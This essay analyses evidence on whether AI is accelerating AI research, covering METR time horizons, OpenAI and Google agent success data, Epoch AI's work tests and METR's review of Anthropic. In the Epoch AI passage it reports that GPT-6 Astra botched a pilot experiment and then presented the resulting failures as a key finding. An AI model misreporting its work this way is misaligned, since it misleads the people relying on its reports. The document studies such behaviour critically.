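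The ECI is useful for checking a surprising time horizon. Marcus observes that Mythos Preview's time horizon caused alarm even though its ECI score was close to the existing trend. Either the measured time horizon was too high by chance, or the model had improved more in software than in other areas, and neither explanation suggests a jump in general ability. But the ECI can't reveal an error that all benchmarks share, such as a bias towards work that is easy to score.

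### Work that a program cannot score

Nearly all of METR's older tasks have this bias, which Naam considers a limitation of benchmarks in general. Witkin cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program must be able to check the answer, no other agents are involved, few tasks require using a scarce resource well, and few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing.

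METR accepts much of this. In its studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. OpenAI's staff give their agents messier work than METR does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

METR also found exponential growth in several other domains, although the horizons differed greatly. But a time horizon may not make sense for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which the time people needed for a task did not predict well whether AI would succeed at it. If a model is as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a ten-hour one, METR's curve of success rate against task length is flat, and there is no meaningful length at which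 success drops to 50%.

METR has therefore begun to test judgment directly. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated (METR, 2026). In one task in the November update, models scored philosophical arguments, probably from the same dataset, and did worse than people. Judging an argument is a reasonable stand-in for part of a researcher's job, because no program can check the answer.

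In another task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, which they can judge well because they do this work themselves. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being worth using. Faisal, however, writes that no model cleared the bar.

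Both sides can find support in these results. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, which fits his and Narayanan's view that people will remain necessary. But the models went from clearly below the bar to borderline in one year, which is fast progress on a task that companies cannot easily train for by automatic scoring. This counts against the strongest version of the sceptical view, in which judgment hardly improves while coding and mathematics improve quickly. Two verbal grades are too few to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

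These tests also have a ceiling. If two experts agree on the better of two arguments 75% of the time, a model with perfect judgment would disagree with each of them fairly often, and its score could look no better than an ordinary expert's. Expert ratings can show that a model is catching up with people, but to show that its judgment is better than theirs, METR would need to check later who was right, for example by seeing whether the research direction the model preferred worked.

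## Whether test results carry over to real research work

Time horizons and benchmark scores come from tasks that evaluators chose, but forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on how well AI does the tasks that researchers at AI companies do every day. In September 2026 OpenAI published the first detailed figures on how often agents succeed at these everyday research tasks, and it updated them in November. Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

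### How OpenAI scores its researchers' requests

OpenAI's data come from researchers' ordinary use of coding agents. A second AI system, an "agentic classifier", later judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long it estimates a person would have taken. Its September chart left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, as well as any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably overrepresents verifiable tasks, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a research plan was good.

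The November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, uses an updated method. An agent counts as successful only if it finishes without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

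In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention, so counting those tasks as failures under the ban on intervention would have cut the success rate by more than half. Some of the interventions probably rescued a failing agent, but others may only have saved time for an agent that would have finished anyway. In those cases, the stricter count understates what the agent could do.

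OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents still failed at about two thirds of half-day tasks when they worked without human direction. These statements are compatible only because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't require the intern to succeed most of the time.

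Success also depends on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with figures from its report cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
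|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

This order doesn't match the usual distinction between verifiable tasks and judgment tasks. Agents do worst at writing the code that serves a model, even though a program can test much of it, and they do well at communication, which is hard to score automatically. If monitoring requests are typically shorter jobs than serving code, task length explains part of the spread. The standard for success may also differ, because a researcher can accept a rough summary more easily than code that almost works.

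### Changes in what researchers delegate

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The effect could be large. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing serving code, and the agents succeeded at the rates in the table. If monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of requests, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

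The bias could also run the other way, because people tend to give better agents harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In about half a year, the share of individual users who had submitted at least one request for a task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still have been messier than a three-hour task in March. In that case, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

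The measured success rates could be too high because some work only looks finished. TechRadar reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. A classifier that evaluates a session when it ends may miss a bug that surfaces a week later. If newer agents make mistakes that are harder to spot, measured growth would also be faster than real growth.

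The success rates also cover only the work researchers chose to delegate, which included very little decision-making. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote between January and August. When OpenAI asked researchers about GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all of the main ideas they named, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. The shift is small, but it took only about two months and concerns the part of research that the sceptics expect people to keep doing.

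### Naam's estimate of the gap

Ramez Naam used the company data to calculate how long tasks can be before agents' success rate falls below 80% (the 80% horizon). He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also estimated the horizons that benchmarks imply, using ECI scores and a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon on METR's tasks. Those estimates are nearly 9 hours for OpenAI and just over 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons from company data. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates how long real tasks can be by a factor of more than 100.

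The benchmark figure is an extrapolation. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, only about 12 times as long as 16 minutes. This lower ratio shows how much the comparison depends on the rule of thumb, although it isn't a better estimate of the gap, because that model is older and comes from another company. If the rule is off by five ECI points for the newest models, the gap is half or twice as large.

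Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure, raising the estimated success rate because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. He says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

The best reply to Naam, which he raises himself, is that the two sides may measure human time differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that METR times people who lack context for the specific task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the area could be as much as ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might then take one of METR's testers 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to about 3.3. That is close to the two- to threefold gap that Redwood Research estimated for 50% horizons. OpenAI's September post describes its measure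 only as the estimated time a human would take, and doesn't specify whether that person already knows the code.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's horizons and the ECI. The chart is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as the length of job an agent can do at work. Whether it also undermines the short timelines depends on how the gap between the two changes.

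### A delay or a widening gap

A constant gap would only delay the forecasts, by about 20 months if it stays at 33 times. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

A small calculation shows why people can look at the same data and disagree about this. It fits METR's straight line for the log-odds of success to OpenAI's figures, using two points for each month. The typical task length is assumed to be 3 hours in the two-to-four-hour group and 6 hours in the four-to-eight-hour group. The result is only illustrative, and the last column extends each trend until agents reach tasks of 40 hours, a working week.

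| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months | Mid-2028 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months | Late 2037 |
| 80% on solvable tasks, if 10% of requests are impossible | 16 minutes | 28 minutes | 9 months | Late 2031 |

The first two rows differ because the curve became flatter. Doubling the length of a task cut the odds of success by half in March but by only 37% in October. The agents had improved most on the longer tasks, which raised the 50% horizon far more than the 80% horizon. Someone who expects superintelligence soon can therefore cite the 50% horizon on real research, which doubles every five months (not much slower than the benchmark trend), while Naam can cite the 80% horizon, which doubles every 19 months. If the 80% trend holds and the benchmark horizon keeps doubling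 every four months, the gap between them doubles about every five months, and the delay between reaching a milestone on the benchmark and reaching it on real research keeps growing.

The slow row is the less reliable of the two because it extends the line to tasks much shorter than two hours. The two lines cross at about 8 minutes, which would mean the October agents were worse than the March agents at anything shorter. That is hard to believe. Either the true curve isn't straight, or researchers had begun to delegate harder short tasks than before. OpenAI's September chart split tasks into several lengths, so Naam had more than two points, but a change in the mix of short tasks would affect his estimate too.

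The third row shows the result if one request in ten is impossible, for instance because the researcher left out something essential. No agent could then succeed at more than 90% of requests, and the 80% horizon would mostly measure how close the agents are to that ceiling. Correcting for the ceiling roughly halves the doubling time. Naam made a similar adjustment and still found slow growth. But this one assumption moves a date by six years, so seven months of data can't show how fast the gap is widening. Google's chart can't show it either, because it covers a single period.

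### Tests with fixed tasks and human judges

The mix of tasks can't shift if evaluators give every new model the same work. Epoch AI has done this with jobs its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results in *We tried to automate Epoch* against the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

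The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. For example, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who reads only the write-up might believe it, so an error like this can do more harm than an obvious failure.

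In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including two newer ones that top the ECI, the broadest index of benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard. A model can therefore lead the index and still produce work that a research organisation would send back.

Automation could still be near. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If that chance is 65%, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% the figure is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. Usable work would then arrive rather suddenly, after a long period in which better scores made little practical difference. Real errors cluster, so the exact numbers would differ. This has already happened with one of Epoch AI's tasks, basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues removed it from the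 test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

The Remote Labor Index, which also uses human judges, shows much faster growth. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and the judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. When the index first appeared, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. The 40% that Christiano cited in November apparently comes from the same index.

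The gain on the index counts against the idea that progress slows down whenever people do the judging. Part of the gain came from better software around the models, and companies can use that software too. But the freelance projects in the index start with a written brief and end with a file. Research may instead start with someone noticing that a result looks odd, so the index is better evidence about contract work than about the research that the feedback loop needs.

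In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work closer to that research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

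One strength of the design is that the agents couldn't find the answers in their training data. The judges also knew the questions better than anyone, though they may have preferred an approach that resembled their own. But the study had only two cases, and judges who would accept such work 30% of the time would still reject both results about half the time. The study therefore rules out that agents using last summer's models nearly always produce acceptable research, but it can't show whether they sometimes do or never do. It also shows that agents can complete the engineering for a research question without producing a result that the judges would accept.

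### Whether successful agents save time

Even an agent that usually succeeds may save little time if people have to explain the task and check the result. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

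The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI tools. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the newer of these had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, discussed in a talk for AI Engineer how familiarity with the coding tool Cursor affects the interpretation of the result. The result still matters as a warning, because models that could do many hour-long benchmark tasks slowed down developers who knew their own code, and the developers didn't notice.

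METR's follow-up used tools from late 2025. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. These are the 1.2x and 1.04x speedups that the AI Futures Project weighed against surveys of Anthropic's staff. METR considered both estimates too low, partly because developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

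A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and does nothing for the rest, for a true saving of 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving falls to 17%. Timing single tasks also makes less sense when one person supervises many agents, and about two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once during peak use in October.

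Companies therefore rely heavily on surveys. In one by OpenAI, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. The 2025 trial is a good reason to discount such answers, because its developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. But such a strong preference is hard to explain if the agents save no time at all.

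Some of OpenAI's evidence is based on what researchers did rather than on anyone's opinion. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal support channels declined too, and as far as OpenAI knows, they did not move to another channel run by people. Agents have apparently taken over much of this troubleshooting. That removes one cause of delay in research, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the total delay it had caused.

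## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Agents that write code and troubleshoot experiments help researchers get more done. For an intelligence explosion, the faster research must also produce better AI that speeds up research again by enough to keep the process going. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is the best public evidence that this feedback already matters, but feedback too weak to sustain itself could also double the pace.

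### How the feedback works

Cunningham and colleagues represent the process as a directed graph, a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it affects. In the simplest loop, more capable models increase research output, more research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce more capable models on the same chips.

The strength of each arrow is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when the quantity before it rises by 1%. The loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 1%, a 1% gain in capability raises research output by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in research output eventually raises efficiency by 1.2%. The loop's strength is then 1 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If the company gains 1% in efficiency from outside, for example by borrowing a competitor's idea, the loop adds another 0.6%,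 then 0.36%, and so on, until the total gain levels off at 2.5%.

A loop like this amplifies progress but can't sustain it. With a strength of exactly 1, later gains would not shrink, and progress could continue at a steady pace with the same staff and chips. Progress would accelerate on its own only if the strength were greater than 1.

Suppose a company's staff and chips stay fixed, and it takes a year to double the efficiency of its algorithms. The better models speed up research, but some of the easiest ideas have already been used. If the speed-up outweighs that loss and each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into five years, because 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. In practice, some limit would stop the process, but the first ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, would take about four and a half years. If each doubling instead takes 1.1 times as long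 as the last, progress keeps slowing down, and the first ten take about 16 years.

These two futures look similar at first. The second doubling takes just under 10 months in one and just over 13 in the other, and noisy measurements could easily hide the difference.

Using the data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although it appeared to be strengthening. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and in their note for METR, two of the economists describe the estimates behind it as very loose and a first draft. They are least certain about the extent to which more capable models speed up improvements in algorithms, which is also the main disagreement between people with short and long timelines.

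In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength on the same scale, the loop's strength is now 0.1 to 0.2, and feedback adds at most a quarter to any gain from outside. He writes that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Both estimates came out before METR published its findings from inside Anthropic.

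### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to their summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, what they could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute, spending on AI agents and internal documents about autonomous research. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff on many topics, but not the most sensitive ones. Anthropic declined to provide relevant information in a few cases.

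NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although the companies have given it access to models and tokens to run them. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they probably did not interpret the data to fit their existing beliefs.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They rose as much in the past year as in the two years before.

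Much of the evidence for acceleration depends on models that outsiders can't test. Infobae reports that Anthropic's own technical document for Haiku 5.5, a recent model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out the view that the pace jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and was otherwise unchanged, though he concedes that one could argue for that view from public models alone.

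METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for flaws in the index as well as statistical noise. For example, the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The evaluators did not all agree, although Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of them supported the estimate of about 2x.

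METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI development. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It thinks AI's contribution has grown over time and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR concluded that AI working on its own can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon.

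If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration of 1.9, the acceleration due to AI is about 1.7. One method adds 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1, which gives 1.72. The other, used in the table, assumes that the causes multiply and gives 1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.67 for AI and 1.14 for everything else. The figure for Haiku 5.5 is a total from all causes, so its match with the AI-only figure is a coincidence.

| Total acceleration | AI's part, if its share is 50% | AI's part, if its share is 80% |
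|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 1.9x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.7x | 2.4x |

AI could therefore be adding between about 10% and 140% to the pace of progress at Anthropic. Every row is consistent with METR's view that AI probably causes most of the acceleration. Forecasters who start from 1.7x are using the middle of a wide range.

### What Anthropic kept secret

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version. Anthropic redacted a detailed description of the data, the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions are hard to describe without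 revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says that exactly what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive, and that publishing it would show others how to go faster. The second reason is plausible if the cause is a research method that others could copy, but less so if it is mainly more spending, because competitors already know they can buy more chips.

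Access to the redacted evidence would not settle every question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic described the acceleration more cautiously in public than in private, even though exaggerating it might have impressed investors before the company's flotation. Its public risk report in August stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public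 report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

A company also has reasons to understate acceleration in a risk report, because a high figure can trigger its own safety commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statements are therefore poor evidence for or against acceleration, which makes an outside assessment more valuable, even with most of its evidence missing.

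### Whether AI is the cause

Even if the measured acceleration is real, AI may not be its main cause. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR used for comparison, the acceleration falls from 1.9x to 1.6x. But the slow period would have to be specific to Anthropic, because Epoch AI found that progress across the industry sped up in those years, apparently due to reasoning models.

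Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that trails its competitors can adopt methods they have already shown to work, and so improve faster than they do until it catches up. If the leading models gain 14 points a year on a capability index, and Anthropic starts 5 points behind and catches up within a year, it gains 19 points. That is 1.4 times the leaders' pace and would look like acceleration even if AI contributed nothing. Catching up could explain part of the rise in late 2025, when METR also thinks other causes were important. It is a poor explanation for gains made after Anthropic caught up, and its models now compete with OpenAI's for the top of the ECI.

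Another possibility is that the index overstates the gain. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump with Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. It also says this model may have used more computing power than the trend would predict, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. METR's evaluators saw the training compute and ruled out faster growth in it as the cause. They also saw later models that continued the fast pace. They were less able to rule out tuning, because the main index is Anthropic's own.

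Computing power for research is a separate issue from computing power for training. A company trains a finished model once, but before that it runs many experiments to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate gives AI credit for the growth in these experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, because otherwise they could not test their extra ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

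software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes both people and AI. If AI makes labour 1.7 times as productive and the company also increases research compute 1.7 times, progress speeds up 1.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. If the two together account for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, AI's share is 55% of that, or 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. AI would then speed up progress about 1.3 times instead of 1.7 times.

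His argument also makes the figures easier to reconcile with modest estimates of uplift. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, AI would have to make labour 2.6 times as productive if research compute stayed the same, but only 1.7 times as productive if compute grew in proportion.

But Tadepalli infers the growth in Anthropic's research compute from the company's incentives. If that compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, it can't explain why progress sped up. Whether the chips' contribution should be counted separately from AI's also depends on the question being asked. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI its progress would have been slower by the full 1.7x, including the part due to the chips. Tadepalli is right to separate the two when the question is whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, because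 a loop that works only while the company keeps buying chips does not sustain itself.

Other critics have made a similar point. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics of METR's study. The objections it lists are that the study lacks empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. All three people work for Anthropic's competitors but were giving personal views. The faster growth in spending is not enough to explain an acceleration, because capabilities on a logarithmic index always grow more slowly than spending. The critics would have to show that spending growth itself sped up.

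OpenAI has seen a much smaller speed-up, even though its researchers also use agents heavily. This weakens the case that AI is the main cause, unless Anthropic's models help researchers more than OpenAI's do. Cunningham and colleagues have published a wish list of quantities that AI companies could measure and safely release. Separate figures for the growth of research compute, staff and AI labour would do more to settle the issue than another staff survey.

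### What staff believe

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. Todd cites two surveys in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In February, the median researcher reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6, and the average for Mythos Preview was four times. In October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

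Greenblatt's formula shows what these reports would imply if they were accurate and research compute did not change.

| Model | Reported uplift | Implied pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2x | 1.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4x | 2.1x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6x | 2.7x |
| Most capable internal model, October | About 12x | 3.9x |

The last figure is above METR's whole range, so either the formula gives labour too much weight or staff overestimate how much AI helps them. METR treated the October figures as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. Anthropic also suspected that the earlier numbers would fall if staff discussed them further. Todd adds that the people who use AI most are more likely to respond. He cites Greenblatt's estimate that the true increase at the time of Mythos Preview was about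 1.6x rather than 4x.

People may also be answering different questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a 4x uplift strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. An engineer who finishes one coding task in a quarter of the usual time may report 4x but mean something weaker.

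METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI and how much faster they worked. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data in an hour, when it would have taken ten hours by hand. The speed-up is tenfold, but without AI the researcher might have made a simple chart in half an hour and learned almost as much. The more people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, the more their speed-up can exceed the increase in the value of what they produce.

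Surveys probably put the uplift from AI too high, and controlled experiments probably put it too low. One developer in the study behind the February update from METR (2026) admitted avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours, because the study might have barred them from using AI. The true uplift could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 12x, and that range is too wide to show whether AI causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

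### Why eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research

A count of code doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years, meaning they added them to the company's shared program, normally after a review. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines, which removes one reason to pad the code.

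Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to calculate what the figure implies. He assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and applied several standard economic models, all of which gave an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

The effect of faster coding on research depends on how coding combines with the rest of the work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else. If every project needs the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double the number of projects and the amount of code. Anthropic's code rose eightfold, so its researchers must now use far more code relative to their other work, perhaps by writing code to test ideas they would once have judged in their heads.

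If coding and other work contribute equally and can partly replace each other, research output might grow with the square root of the code. Eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research, which fits Kwa's result. But if the extra lines are worth so little that all the code together is only twice as valuable as before, the same formula gives 1.4 times. A commenter on Kwa's note describes something similar in product development, where the team can test more ideas more cheaply but finds good ones about as often as before.

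Redwood Research has published an exchange on the same issue. One side guesses that engineers are less than twice as productive even if AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce lots of code with very little value. The other side objects that good organisations still review what they merge, so this would require the quality of their code to have fallen a long way. Both can be right, because a reviewer can confirm that a tool works and is well written even if nobody would have thought it worth building by hand.

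Anthropic has also published results from narrower tests, which Tom's Hardware describes as self-reported and unaudited. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast eleven months later. This is a large gain on work that directly helps in developing new models. But there is much less room for improvement if engineers have already tuned the code that a company uses for its largest training runs.

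Anthropic's index of research automation comes closer to measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. The company said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its internal research by mid-2027. If the shares measure working time and AI did its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, staff would get through 1.35 times as much work. For AI to produce a 1.7x speedup, its help with the other 74% would also have to contribute a lot.

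### What a doubling reveals about the loop

Even if AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, the feedback may be too weak to sustain itself. When staff and computing power grow at a steady rate, a feedback loop of strength *s* below 1 eventually raises the pace of progress by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*). A strength of 0.41 raises it to about 1.7x, where it stays. With a loop stronger than 1, the pace would also pass through 1.7x but would keep rising. Telling the two apart requires later estimates of the pace, along with data on how fast staff and computing power were growing.

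METR's result counts against Naam's estimate. On the same scale, his strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the pace to at most 1.25 times what it would otherwise be in the long run. He could still be right if most of the speed-up has other causes, as Tadepalli argues, or if it is temporary. When AI suddenly becomes more useful, progress can speed up while researchers use it to work through ideas they already had, then slow down once those ideas run out.

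### How a bottleneck would end the feedback

A bottleneck weakens the loop by making extra research labour less useful. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes researchers twice as productive, but the next doubling requires 30% more research progress. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour without adding research compute raises the pace of research by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Because the pace rises by more than 30%, the next doubling takes 0.89 times as long, and progress accelerates.

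If experiments become so scarce that the exponent on labour drops from 0.55 to 0.3, twice as much labour multiplies the pace by only 1.23, and the next doubling takes 1.06 times as long. The AI researchers are as capable as before and still do useful work, but each doubling takes longer than the last unless the company buys more chips.

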